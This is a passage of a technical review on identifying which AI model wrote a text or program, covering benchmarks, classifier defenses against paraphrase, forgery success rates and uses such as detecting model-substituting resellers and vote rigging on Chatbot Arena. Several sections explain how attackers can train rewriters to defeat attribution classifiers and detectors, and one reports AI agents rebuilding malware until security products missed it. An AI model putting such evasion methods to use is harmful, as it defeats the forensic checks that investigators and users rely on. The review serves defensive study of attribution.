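*AICD Bench* does not report separate attribution scores for new subjects, but it does test how well classifiers tell AI code from human code on them. The classifiers were trained only on solutions to algorithm problems in three programming languages. Their average macro-F1 was 0.63 on the same kind of problems in the same languages, 0.42 on algorithm problems in new languages, and 0.20 on research code and general software in the original languages. Changing the code's purpose therefore lowered scores more than changing its language. Attribution classifiers rely on many of the same traits, including names and comments, so their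 scores would probably fall too.

### How 88% accuracy can mean almost nothing

*SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the same six researchers ran on these problems. In Subtask B, teams had to attribute each program to a human or to one of ten model families. As in *AICD Bench*, the test included new models from families that appeared in the training data.

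People wrote 442,000 of the 500,000 training programs. OpenAI's models, the largest of the AI families, contributed 10,000, while Gemma and BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, contributed 2,000 each. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, first trained CodeBERT on this mixture without correcting for the imbalance. Its accuracy was 88.4%, but its macro-F1 was 0.086.

Both figures are almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "human". Its accuracy would equal the human share, 88.4%. Its F1 for the human class would be

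2 × 442,000 / (442,000 + 500,000) = 0.938,

and zero for each of the ten families, which averages out at 0.938 / 11, or 0.085. (Chauhan and Nur put this baseline at 0.091 and so judge their classifier to be slightly worse than it, but the formula gives the lower figure.)

Chauhan and Nur then weighted errors on each class in proportion to its rarity, so that misjudging one Gemma program counted as much as misjudging 221 human ones. Macro-F1 rose to 0.345 on the validation programs, and accuracy fell to 78.7%. The accuracy was lost on human programs. Chauhan and Nur explain the loss by AI programs that the classifier now attributes correctly, but correct attributions can only raise accuracy. Since humans wrote 88.4% of the programs, an accuracy of 78.7% means that the classifier attributed at least 11% of the human programs to some AI model. This is a serious drawback where the writer might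 be a person, even though attribution among models improved.

Even a good classifier scores badly on rare classes when one class is so common. Suppose a classifier finds all 2,000 Gemma programs but also attributes 1% of the human programs, or 4,420, to Gemma. Its F1 for Gemma would be 2 × 2,000 / (2,000 + 6,420), or 0.48. The same classifier, with the same error rate, would score 0.995 if there were 2,000 human programs instead of 442,000.

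Other teams did better, but not by much. The organizers' CodeBERT baseline scored 0.229 on the official test. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports 0.396 for a classifier based on the 7-billion-parameter model CodeGemma, which came 13th of 34. Discarding programs from the common classes to balance the very uneven data lowered its score to 0.357. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came seventh with 0.422, using class weights and the combined answers of several training runs. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026) came fifth with ModernBERT, which beat networks trained specifically on code, as it had in *AICD Bench*.

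### Why one study finds 95% and another 0.15

Other studies still reported high scores that year. *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 95.6% on Wikipedia-style text in a study of six model families. Bisztray and colleagues correctly classified 95.4% of C programs. These results do not necessarily contradict *AICD Bench*, because the studies set their classifiers different problems.

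Part of the gap arises because the 95% figures are for a study's best classifier, while 0.149 is an average that includes many failures. The comparable best score is 0.328. The choice of classifier also matters more on a hard problem. On chat replies, Sun and colleagues got between 90.5% and 92.1% from four older neural networks and 97.1% from the newest. In *AICD Bench*, the six neural networks ranged from 0.054 to 0.328.

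The choice of candidates explains much of the remaining difference. Bisztray and colleagues chose five models from five companies and gave each model its own label. The labels in *AICD Bench* each cover several models, and some labels are closely related, such as Gemini and Gemma. By the rough rule above, accuracy can fall quickly when the list of candidates is long and many of them are similar.

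Class balance matters because macro-F1 gives every family equal weight, but rare families provide fewer training examples. Sun and colleagues' accuracy on prose kept improving until they had about 10,000 replies per model, five times the number of Gemma programs in the competition's training set.

In the controlled studies, every model answered the same prompts, and the test tasks often closely resembled the training tasks, so a classifier only had to learn how each model handles a known kind of task. The *AICD Bench* programs come from several older collections and from models prompted in different ways, some with a description of a program and others with just a comment. They also span nine languages. A trait that identifies Qwen's Python solutions to contest problems may not help identify its PHP programs.

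The length of books helps explain why they were so easy to attribute. XLM-RoBERTa reads 512 tokens at a time, so Greco and colleagues split each book into pieces and averaged the results. An average book yields roughly 170 pieces, so a classifier that favors the right author only slightly on each piece will almost certainly identify it from the average. The programs in *AICD Bench* have a median length of about 40 lines, and its neural classifiers read at most 512 tokens of each, so there are no other pieces to offset a wrong guess.

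No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how many points each one takes off a classifier's score. The two largest benchmarks here also don't test these conditions in combination with disguise. Greco and colleagues left disguised books for future work, and *AICD Bench* tests disguised code separately from attribution.

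## Classifiers built to withstand rewriting

Most of the classifiers in the disguise tests so far were not built to withstand rewriting. Researchers have built several that are, and report that they outperform conventional classifiers by up to 27 percentage points. But nearly all of these results come from tests with a fixed set of alterations, and someone who knows how a defense works can choose different ones.

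### Training on rewritten texts

The simplest defense is to add rewritten texts to the training set, each labelled with the model that wrote the original. In Armstrong's test, this nearly doubled accuracy on paraphrased passages. Accuracy also stayed high on kinds of rewriting the classifier had not been trained on, at least within one experimental set-up.

The developer has to guess which rewriter a suspicious text went through, and a wrong guess can make the classifier less accurate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that model A opens 40% of its replies with "Certainly" and model B opens 40% of its replies with "Sure". One rewriter changes every "Certainly" to "Of course" and leaves "Sure" alone, while another changes every "Sure" to "Of course" and leaves "Certainly" alone. A classifier trained on output from the first rewriter learns that "Of course" means A, so it will lean towards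 A for 40% of B's replies when they have gone through the second. A classifier trained without any examples of "Of course" would have classified those replies by their other traits.

Training on both rewriters' output prevents this mistake, because "Of course" then occurs equally often in A's and B's texts. But the phrase then no longer helps distinguish A from B, unless the classifier can tell which rewriter was used. Training on a wider mix of rewriters therefore prevents more mistakes of this kind but leaves the classifier fewer clues to learn from.

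The developer also has to rewrite every candidate's texts. If only Claude's training texts were paraphrased, the classifier could learn to treat the paraphraser's habits as signs of Claude. Paraphrasing only some of the texts can also make a test misleading. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested a method that gives a model's text a recognisable signature by steering the model's internal activity. The method was less accurate when DIPPER had paraphrased both the human and the AI texts than when it had paraphrased only the AI texts. Paraphrasing apparently made human texts look like the model's, which a test with untouched human texts couldn't reveal.

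Someone who knows that a classifier was trained on paraphrases can pick a rewriter that the developer is unlikely to have used, or train their own. Yuan and colleagues' forger would be a natural test for such classifiers, but it has only been tested against classifiers trained on unmodified text.

### Pulling each model's texts together

A neural network classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. Ordinary training only adjusts the network to give the right label the highest score. Contrastive training uses the same texts but also moves the embeddings of texts written by the same model closer together and those of texts written by different models further apart.

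A common way to do this is the triplet loss, which takes three texts at a time: an anchor *a*, a text *p* from the same source and a text *n* from a different one. *CoTSRF* (2025), which applies it to another kind of fingerprint, uses this form for each triplet:

loss = max(0, ‖*z*ₐ − *z*ₚ‖ − ‖*z*ₐ − *z*ₙ‖ + *δ*),

where *z* is a text's embedding, ‖·‖ is distance and *δ* is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose *p* is 0.4 from the anchor, *n* is 0.6 away and the margin is 0.3. The loss is then 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.1, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Once *n* is at least 0.7 away, the loss is zero and this triplet needs no further change.

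The margin gives some protection against rewriting. If a rewriter moves the anchor by a distance *ε*, its distance to *p* grows by at most *ε* and its distance to *n* shrinks by at most *ε*. The anchor therefore stays closer to *p* as long as 2*ε* is less than the margin *δ*, so with a margin of 0.3 it can move by almost 0.15. But the formula doesn't limit how far a paraphrase moves a text. A developer could add paraphrases as extra examples of *p*, which would teach the network to keep them close to the originals, but would again have to guess which rewriter will be used.

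Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *T5-CSBoost*, added a triplet loss to T5-Sentinel, an earlier classifier in which the language model T5 reads a text and then predicts the next token, which stands for the source. The new version keeps this method and the same small network, but applies the extra loss to the embeddings that T5 produces just before this prediction. Kulatilleke and colleagues present it as an alternative to training on attacks.

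One paper reports that its classifier achieved the best results so far at naming the source of texts in a collection called OpenLLMText, and better resisted edits of words and characters at up to 90% intensity. Edits that heavy would ruin most texts, so they are more a stress test than a plausible disguise. The classifier also ranked first on MAGE, a benchmark with unseen models, unseen subjects and extreme paraphrasing. However, MAGE tests whether a classifier can tell AI text from human text, so success there doesn't mean that the classifier can still name the model after a paraphrase. The classifier may also have ranked first despite losing a lot of accuracy.

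An attacker who knew the method could train a similar network and use it to search for the rewrite that moves a text's embedding furthest from its source. That shift could exceed the margin, which was designed for small shifts.

### Learning style from people

In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a network on human writing, specifically comments by five million Reddit users. They used contrastive training to make the network's representations similar for samples that one user wrote at different times and dissimilar for samples by different users. Because people change subject more often than style, this encourages the network to ignore the subject.

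To attribute a text, an investigator needs only a handful of passages from each candidate model. The network combines each candidate's passages into one embedding *r* and the suspicious passages into another, *q*. It then compares them by their cosine similarity,

cos(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*r*‖).

The candidate with the highest similarity is the most likely source. Most of the passages were about 128 tokens long. Combining several gave the best results, because a habit such as reusing an uncommon word rarely shows up in a few sentences.

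Adding a new model or a new rewriter requires a few new samples but no retraining. Rivera Soto and colleagues also paraphrased the reference passages, so that an investigator who suspects a paraphrase can compare the text with paraphrased samples of each candidate. With five candidates and four possible rewriters, that takes 25 small sets of references, one original and four paraphrased for each candidate.

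Guessing the rewriter this way takes little effort, but the investigator still has to guess. Each added set of reference passages also gives a wrong candidate another chance to be the closest match. A forger with a privately trained rewriter could defeat the comparison, since the investigator can't run the reference passages through it. The approach dates from the time of Llama 2 and GPT-4, and Rivera Soto and colleagues tested it on product reviews written by those models.

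### How likely was each model to write this?

Ko and colleagues built their classifier, ATLAS, by making a slightly adapted version of one language model, Qwen2.5 7B, for each candidate family. They trained each version only to predict that family's text one token at a time, not to choose between labels. To classify a text, ATLAS picks the family whose version predicts the text best.

Simply multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens would let a few unusual ones decide the result. Suppose nine tokens of a text are each 1.2 times as likely under version A as under version B, and a tenth is 100 times as likely under B. Multiplied together, the ten tokens favor B by about 19 to 1. ATLAS instead limits what each token can contribute. Leaving out some details, the score of A for one token is

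min(1, *p*(A) / *p*(B)),

and ATLAS averages these scores over the text. A then scores (9 × 1 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.90 and B scores (9 × 0.83 + 1) / 10 = 0.85, so A wins. A forger who plants one phrase typical of the target gains little from it.

Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS and other classifiers on output from one version of each of five model families, with versions including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then tested the classifiers on later versions, on new kinds of text written under a persona, and on text that combined both changes. Random guessing among the five families would be correct 20% of the time.

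| Classifier | Familiar texts | New kinds of text | New model versions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Rao and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | 99.5% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 63.5% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

ATLAS made little difference on familiar texts but was 12 points ahead of the next best classifier on new versions. Limiting each token's influence accounted for four to five points of its accuracy on those versions. It still misclassified about a quarter of the texts when both conditions changed, although none of them had been disguised.

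La Cava and Tagarelli's classifier, which uses contrastive training, did no better here than the others. Contrastive training didn't help much against light rewriting either. When models rewrote their own news articles, this classifier and another contrastive one lost 11 to 12 points, about as much as Sun and colleagues' classifier and far more than ATLAS. Contrastive training alone evidently isn't enough, though T5-CSBoost might do better because it differs from both classifiers in other ways.

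Ko and colleagues didn't test ATLAS on text that one candidate wrote and a different model rewrote. Limiting each token's influence should help against a few planted phrases, but a full paraphrase changes most of the tokens. An attacker could also train a copy of ATLAS to practise against, since training it takes little data. With only 1,000 training texts per family, ATLAS was 80.1% accurate on new versions, better than Rao and colleagues' classifier with about 30 times as many.

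### Traits below the wording

Another approach is to measure something that a faithful rewriter has to keep. Kikteva and colleagues use the structure of a text's reasoning. Software called an argument miner turns the text into a graph whose points are claims and whose lines are the links between them. For example, a hypothetical text might argue for closing a bridge because its cables are corroded, support this with an inspection report and concede that traffic will suffer. Its graph might have lines of support from the report to the corrosion and from the corrosion to the closure, and a line of conflict from the traffic to the closure.

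A paraphraser can reword all of this without changing any line of the graph. If one model tends to give several separate reasons and another to build chains of reasons, that difference should remain after paraphrasing. Kikteva and colleagues feed the graphs to a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates its description of each point with information from linked points and then classifies the whole graph.

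Their classifier beat Longformer, a neural network that processes the text itself, by up to 27 percentage points on texts that had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back. On texts by model versions missing from the training data, it led by 19 points. The 27-point lead comes from the most favorable comparison, and it could mean 90% against 63% or 47% against 20%. Only a classifier that scored near 90% would be much use to an investigator.

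Relying on reasoning graphs instead of wording may lower accuracy on unaltered text, where the wording is the best evidence. Modarres and colleagues measured how much each kind of trait reveals about which model wrote a reply, before and after another model paraphrases it, though they didn't test reasoning graphs. For the last column, they also removed the paraphrase's formatting, punctuation and capitals, and cut off its beginning and end.

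| Traits given to the classifier (chance 12.5%) | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and short character strings | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Meaning (an embedding) | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All of these | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

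Paraphrasing hurt the word-based classifier most, but it started so far ahead that it still scored ten points higher than the meaning-based one. The losses were small compared with those of classifiers trained only on originals, so Modarres and colleagues probably trained theirs on paraphrases too. Without such training, the word-based classifier might lose its lead.

Classifying replies by meaning became much more accurate once the researchers removed what all the models' replies had in common. They averaged the embeddings of all eight models' replies to a prompt and subtracted that average from each reply's embedding, much as Guo and colleagues tried to subtract the task from code. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on original replies and from 57.8% to 75.2% on paraphrases, the best result for each. An investigator could do this only by knowing or guessing the prompt and giving it to every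 candidate model, which is realistic for a summary of a known article but not for an anonymous letter.

An attacker who knows that a classifier uses reasoning graphs can ask the rewriter to change the reasoning, for example by merging two reasons, adding a minor objection or moving the evidence. Such changes risk altering the content, so this defense does make disguise harder. But the attacker may not need to change the reasoning. The argument miner infers the links from the wording, so removing words like "because" and "however" could make it draw a different graph. Many texts, such as recipes and product descriptions, also contain little argument.

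### Undoing the paraphrase

In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) leave the classifier unchanged and try to restore the original text. They trained the language model Mistral 7B on pairs of originals and paraphrases to produce the original from the paraphrase. A second network first checks whether a text is a paraphrase. If it is, the system writes 100 reconstructions and gives the classifier the one whose style differs most from the paraphrase.

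The defense was tested with seven programs that tell AI text from human text. The test texts were human originals, paraphrases of human texts (which still counted as human), and paraphrases of AI texts. The table gives the AUROC of four of the programs before and after the defense was added.

| Detector | Reddit comments | Scientific abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
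| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| RADAR | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Entropy | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.71 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 22% relative to each starting score. The average gain in AUROC is about 0.12. Some of the largest relative gains were for Entropy, which did worse than guessing on two collections. Reversing its answers on the scientific abstracts would have raised its score from 0.39 to 0.61, almost as much as the defense did.

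The better detectors' gains depend on recognising paraphrases. Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried a simpler way to recognise them, which measures how much the reconstruction changes a text. It worked poorly on scientific abstracts, where the defense with this method lowered Binoculars' score from 0.92 to 0.86.

RADAR's scores illustrate the problem of having to guess which model will rewrite a text. Although RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing model, it did badly on the Reddit comments paraphrased by three small chat models, but very well on the abstracts and reviews paraphrased by DIPPER. The comments were also short and informal, which may have contributed to the low scores.

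Reconstruction seems to depend less on the exact match, because different paraphrasers change text in some of the same ways. A system trained on film reviews improved six of the seven detectors on scientific abstracts and left RADAR at 0.99. Rivera Soto and colleagues also applied the system trained on Reddit comments to GPT-4's paraphrases of human comments, although its training had included none from GPT-4. Overlap with the original wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.21 for the paraphrase to 0.41 for the best of 100 reconstructions, but finding the best one requires the original. A typical reconstruction reached 0.26, and its style was hardly closer to the original than the paraphrase's (0.62 against 0.61). AI text is easier to restore, and a typical reconstruction of it doubled the overlap from 0.17 to 0.34 for the three paraphrasers used in training.

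Nobody appears to have tested whether reconstruction helps identify the source model. This is harder than AI-or-human detection because the reconstructed text has to resemble the output of the specific model that wrote the original, not just machine text in general. A reconstruction model trained on several models' texts might give them all the same style. By the data-processing inequality, reconstruction can't add information about the source that the paraphrase has lost. It could still help a classifier trained only on original texts, by restoring the surviving clues to the form they take in those texts.

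An attacker could get past the defense with a paraphrase that the first network doesn't detect. The attacker could also run the published method on each draft and keep one that the classifier still misattributes after reconstruction.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

All these results come from fixed tests, in which the researchers choose the alterations without trying to defeat the particular defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense and designs the rewriting to beat it. Let *f* be the classifier, *S* the true source of a text *x*, and *R* a rewriter from the set of all those the attacker could use. A fixed test measures

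Pr[*f*(*R*(*x*)) = *S*]

for one or a few choices of *R*. Against an informed attacker, what counts is the lowest value over the whole set. A fixed result can't be lower than that minimum, so it gives an upper limit on the accuracy that an investigator could rely on. An adaptive test also gives only an upper limit, since the attacker may not find the best rewriter, but usually a much lower one.

In tests of attribution by text alone, only one defense appears to have been tested against an attacker who adapted to it. Yuan and colleagues gave their classifiers an extra candidate, but further training largely restored the forger's success. Training on rewrites, contrastive training, ATLAS, reasoning graphs and reconstruction have no comparable test. In related work on detecting AI-written code, Yin and colleagues evidently tested their retrained detector on programs designed to fool the earlier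 version. RADAR was trained against a paraphraser that adapted to it, but later tests used fixed paraphrasers.

Research on the fingerprints that developers use to prove somebody has copied their model has the same gap. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that researchers had mostly tested these fingerprints against benign changes, and develops adaptive attacks on them.

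An adaptive attack takes more than repeated attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on news summaries, the larger model wrote five versions of each rewrite. A version picked at random reached the target 48.2% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and the forger could recognise a success, the forger would have succeeded 96% of the time. Picking the version that the stand-in classifier rated highest raised the success rate to only 54.1%. The versions were probably too similar, and the stand-in couldn't exactly predict the other classifiers' results.

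Training the rewriter on the stand-in's ratings worked better. The small model reached the target 45.3% of the time after learning to imitate the selected rewrites, and 63.9% after further training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-rated versions. A final round of training on its own attempts raised the rate to 70.2%.

The same procedure would also test most of the defenses here. The attacker would replace the stand-in with their own copy of ATLAS or a contrastive classifier, train the rewriter against that copy, and then try the rewriter on a version trained on other texts. Reasoning graphs would slow the training, because every draft would have to go through the argument miner, and the rewriter would have to change the reasoning without making the text wrong. These obstacles could make reasoning graphs harder to beat, but only if the argument miner isn't easy to fool.

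## What an attribution is worth as evidence

How far a user should trust a classifier's answer in a dispute depends not only on its score on a fixed test, but also on how many of the texts in question are disguised and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The last two vary with the use.

### Who gains from a disguise

A service can charge for an expensive model, run a cheaper one and keep the difference, and its customers see only the replies. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this substitution in "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers and tested three of the services. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers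 also checked 24 model offerings with a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to specially written questions with those of known models, and 11 failed.

Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence, but not proof, that a service has swapped models, since the test can err and an unstable service can also give bad answers. A reseller who expects such checks has a reason to disguise the cheap model's replies, and Yuan and colleagues' rewriter could process a thousand summaries for about a cent. The reseller could also send only some requests to the cheap model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. The same paper cites GhostPrint, which fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests, so its replies need no separate rewriter.

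In disputes between AI companies, the model hidden behind another's name may be the more expensive of the two. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses Moonshot of forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some users of its models in coding tools, and says both companies collected Claude's answers to train their own models.

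Yuan and colleagues cite this report as an example of where attribution by style might help, but the evidence Anthropic describes comes from networks of fraudulent accounts and the requests that reached its servers, rather than from style. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). According to SecurityBrief UK, it based those accusations on IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the companies' infrastructure. Because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and its records can't be searched from outside, a method that needs only the text would be valuable to outsiders.

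Similar style can't settle such a dispute, though. Ko and colleagues' classifier assigned 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude. This might be because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, because a service passed the requests to Claude, or because the two models happen to write alike. If a service did forward requests, a researcher who collected "Kimi" replies from it would also train the classifier on some of Claude's replies mislabelled as Kimi's. A company that expected to be accused could have another model reword the answers before training on them, which would probably make the styles less similar while preserving much of what its model learns from the answers.

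People's motive to disguise code depends on whether the investigator is looking for mistakes or malice. If one model often writes a particular security flaw, a company may want to find all the code in its systems that the model wrote. The company's programmers gain nothing from disguising that code, so the main threats to accuracy are formatters, minifiers and later edits. Malware authors, however, do have a reason to disguise their code. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The agents were evading security products, not an attribution classifier, but the group could run the same loop against any classifier it had a copy of.

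Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, not the person who used it. An investigator can use it to decide which provider's records to request, but those records can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an organization's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so the account records would have led an investigator first to that organization, itself a victim.

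### When identifying the model is the abuse

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two replies, and it reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. Anyone who can recognize the models beforehand can vote for a favourite regardless of quality. An attacker can therefore use an attribution classifier to cheat, and the platform would benefit from disguising the replies.

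Two studies from January 2025 showed that it was easy to identify which model wrote a text. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested simple word-count classifiers on 22 models. With suitable prompts, the classifiers could tell most of these models from the rest more than 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier on the harder task of naming the exact model among 25. It was right 77% to 80% of the time on new prompts, against 4% by chance.

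Both teams estimated the damage in simulations, without casting votes on the real site. The first team found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could shift a model's rank. Min and colleagues needed only hundreds, because the site calculates all its ratings together, so a vote between two models can affect the rank of a third.

An attacker who wants to shift a ranking can also tolerate many mistakes. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in 10% of the simulated comparisons, their best strategies raised a model by eight places. When they hid them in half, one strategy still raised it by six. A classifier that failed that often would be too unreliable to justify accusing a reseller of fraud, because each mistake may harm an honest business.

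The proposed protections mostly make it harder to cast many votes. The first team worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on measures such as logins, reCAPTCHA tests, rate limits and detection of suspicious users, and concluded that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings in this way. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. In their simulation, this reduced the gain in rank from about ten places to six or seven.

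Disguising the replies would be a more direct protection, but removing the formatting would hide little, and if the site paraphrased every reply, voters would be judging the paraphraser's writing along with the model's.

### How forgery changes what a label means

Yuan and colleagues' study had four candidate models and an average accuracy of 85.9%. Suppose a classifier with that accuracy receives 250 texts from each model and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong answers. It then labels about 215 of model T's texts "T", along with about 35 (4.7%) of the other 750. Of the 250 texts labelled "T", 85.9% came from T.

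Now suppose somebody rewrites some of the other models' texts to pass for T's, with the 60.8% success rate of Yuan and colleagues' rewriter.

| Forged texts, out of 750 | T's own texts labelled "T" | Unaltered texts by others labelled "T" | Forgeries labelled "T" | Share of "T" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 35 | 0 | 86% |
| 150 | 215 | 28 | 91 | 64% |
| 750 | 215 | 0 | 456 | 32% |

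This illustration uses averages from one study, and nobody knows what share of real texts is forged. But it shows that the same label can be much stronger or weaker evidence depending on which other texts are being classified, even though the classifier recognizes T's own texts equally well in every row.

Bayes' rule separates the two things that determine the result:

odds that T wrote the text = prior odds × Pr["T" | T wrote it] / Pr["T" | another model wrote it].

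T wrote a quarter of the texts, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. Without forgery, the label multiplies these odds by 0.859 / 0.047, or about 18. With 150 forgeries it multiplies them by 5.4, and with 750 by only 1.4. In the last case, the label raises the probability that T wrote the text only from 25% to 32%.

The success rate of forgeries also varies by target, which the averages don't show. With 150 forgeries, 71% of the "T" labels would be correct at the 39.7% success rate that Yuan and colleagues measured for imitations of Claude, and 62% would be correct at 70.3%, the highest rate they measured for any target.

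A model missing from the classifier's list can make its labels similarly unreliable, even if nobody forges a text. Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed 82.8% of replies from Grok, which was not on its list, to ChatGPT. If a fifth, unlisted model supplied another 250 texts and the classifier labeled the same share "T", only 47% of the "T" labels would be correct.

A forger could also defeat a stricter standard of proof with very little work. Suppose a court or company wanted 95% of the labels to be correct, and an improved classifier never labeled another model's unaltered text "T". If everything else stayed the same, 19 attempted forgeries among the 750 texts, including the failed ones, would push the share of correct labels below 95%.

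An auditor who can collect many texts from one service has better evidence than an investigator with a single document. On the same averages, the classifier would label about 86 of every 100 summaries "T" if the seller were honestly supplying T, and about 61 if the seller were passing off forgeries. Most labels would be "T" in both cases, so a majority vote would fail to expose the forger. But if the errors were independent, chance would rarely move either count by more than ten, so an auditor who knew to expect 86 would notice the difference. The auditor would have to measure the expected count by giving the genuine model the same prompts under the same settings.

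### What a stress test must report

A robustness score can support a decision only if the test conditions resembled those of the decision. The table lists what a reader needs to know and, for each point, a result that shows how much it can matter.

| What the test must report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The classifier's training data | Armstrong's classifier identified 51.0% of paraphrases after training on originals alone, and 99.8% after training on rewritten examples too |
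| Rewriters not seen in training | Armstrong's accuracy fell to 83.4% on the hardest kind of rewriting left out of training |
| An attacker who adapts to the classifier | Yuan and colleagues' larger rewriter raised its success from 19.0% to 69.3% by training further after the classifiers gained an extra label |
| Whether the rewrites kept the meaning | An AI judge found only 37.1% of Yuan and colleagues' forged news summaries free of serious errors |
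| Results on unseen models | Sun and colleagues' classifier gave most of an unlisted model's replies to one wrong candidate |
| Error rates at the threshold actually used | Krishna and colleagues found that DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's texts when it could flag only 1% of human ones |
| The length of the texts | Sun and colleagues' classifier was right about half the time on the first token and improved until it had about 256 |

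A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The AUROC measures performance over all possible thresholds, including some that would wrongly flag too many people to be usable. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate and reporting how many machine-written texts the detector still catches. They write that even a 1% rate is probably too high in practice. To get any positive result for DetectGPT on GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia articles, they had to let it flag 20% of human texts, and it then caught 26.5% of GPT-3.5's.

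For model attribution, the relevant figure is how often the classifier names model T when another model wrote the text, both before and after rewriting. Readers can calculate this rate from a confusion matrix, but not from overall accuracy alone.

A test should also combine paraphrasing with new models, because a classifier might handle paraphrases of familiar models' texts and unaltered texts from new models but fail on paraphrases of new models' texts. The combined drop in accuracy may not equal the sum of the separate drops, since the two changes may remove the same clues or different ones.

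A low attribution score after rewriting exaggerates the threat if most of the texts lost their meaning, because few attackers would use such texts. But a high score proves little about the classifier's robustness if the rewriter barely changed anything.

### Searching a provider's records

The simplest evidence that doesn't depend on style is a record of what a model wrote. Krishna and colleagues propose that the model's provider store its replies and search them. Their method scores the similarity between a suspicious text and each stored reply, and reports a match if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

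The researchers tested this with 15 million stored texts, all written by one model. With the threshold set so that 1% of human texts would match by mistake, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased texts in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. Increasing the store from one million texts to 15 million lowered the detection rate by one percentage point on the books and almost ten on Wikipedia, since a larger store contains more accidental near-matches. A popular chatbot may produce more than 15 million texts in a few days.

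The length of the text mattered more. With two million stored texts, the search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases from their first 20 words, and accuracy began to level off at about 50 words. The method is therefore weak for short messages. Matching shared words with BM25, a standard search formula, worked better than comparing representations of meaning. When the store held three models' answers to the same questions, BM25 found 95.2% of one model's most heavily paraphrased answers, while comparing representations of meaning found 75.4%.

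The provider has to build and maintain the store, which Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 would take about five terabytes a month for ChatGPT. Searches also put users' privacy at risk, because the results could show a stranger what the model told somebody else. The method doesn't work for open models that people run on their own computers, since nobody collects the replies.

A match has further weaknesses as evidence of which model wrote a text. The 1% error rate applies to human texts. Another model's summary of the same news article might match much more often, because it reports the same facts in many of the same words. If ten providers each searched their stores with an independent 1% error rate, at least one would wrongly report a match for almost 10% of human texts. A forger could also plant a match by pasting a text into a chatbot and asking it to repeat the words. The provider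 could detect this from its record of the conversation, but someone told only "match" or "no match" could not.

### Testing a live service

A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting another model can test the service by sending it prompts. The usual test sends the same prompts to the model's official service and the suspect one, then calculates whether a single source could plausibly have produced both sets of answers. The test requires access to the genuine model but no help from the reseller. It can't identify which model wrote an existing document.

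*KBF* (2026) tests for model substitution with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried on 16 commercial model services and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. Sixteen checks are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

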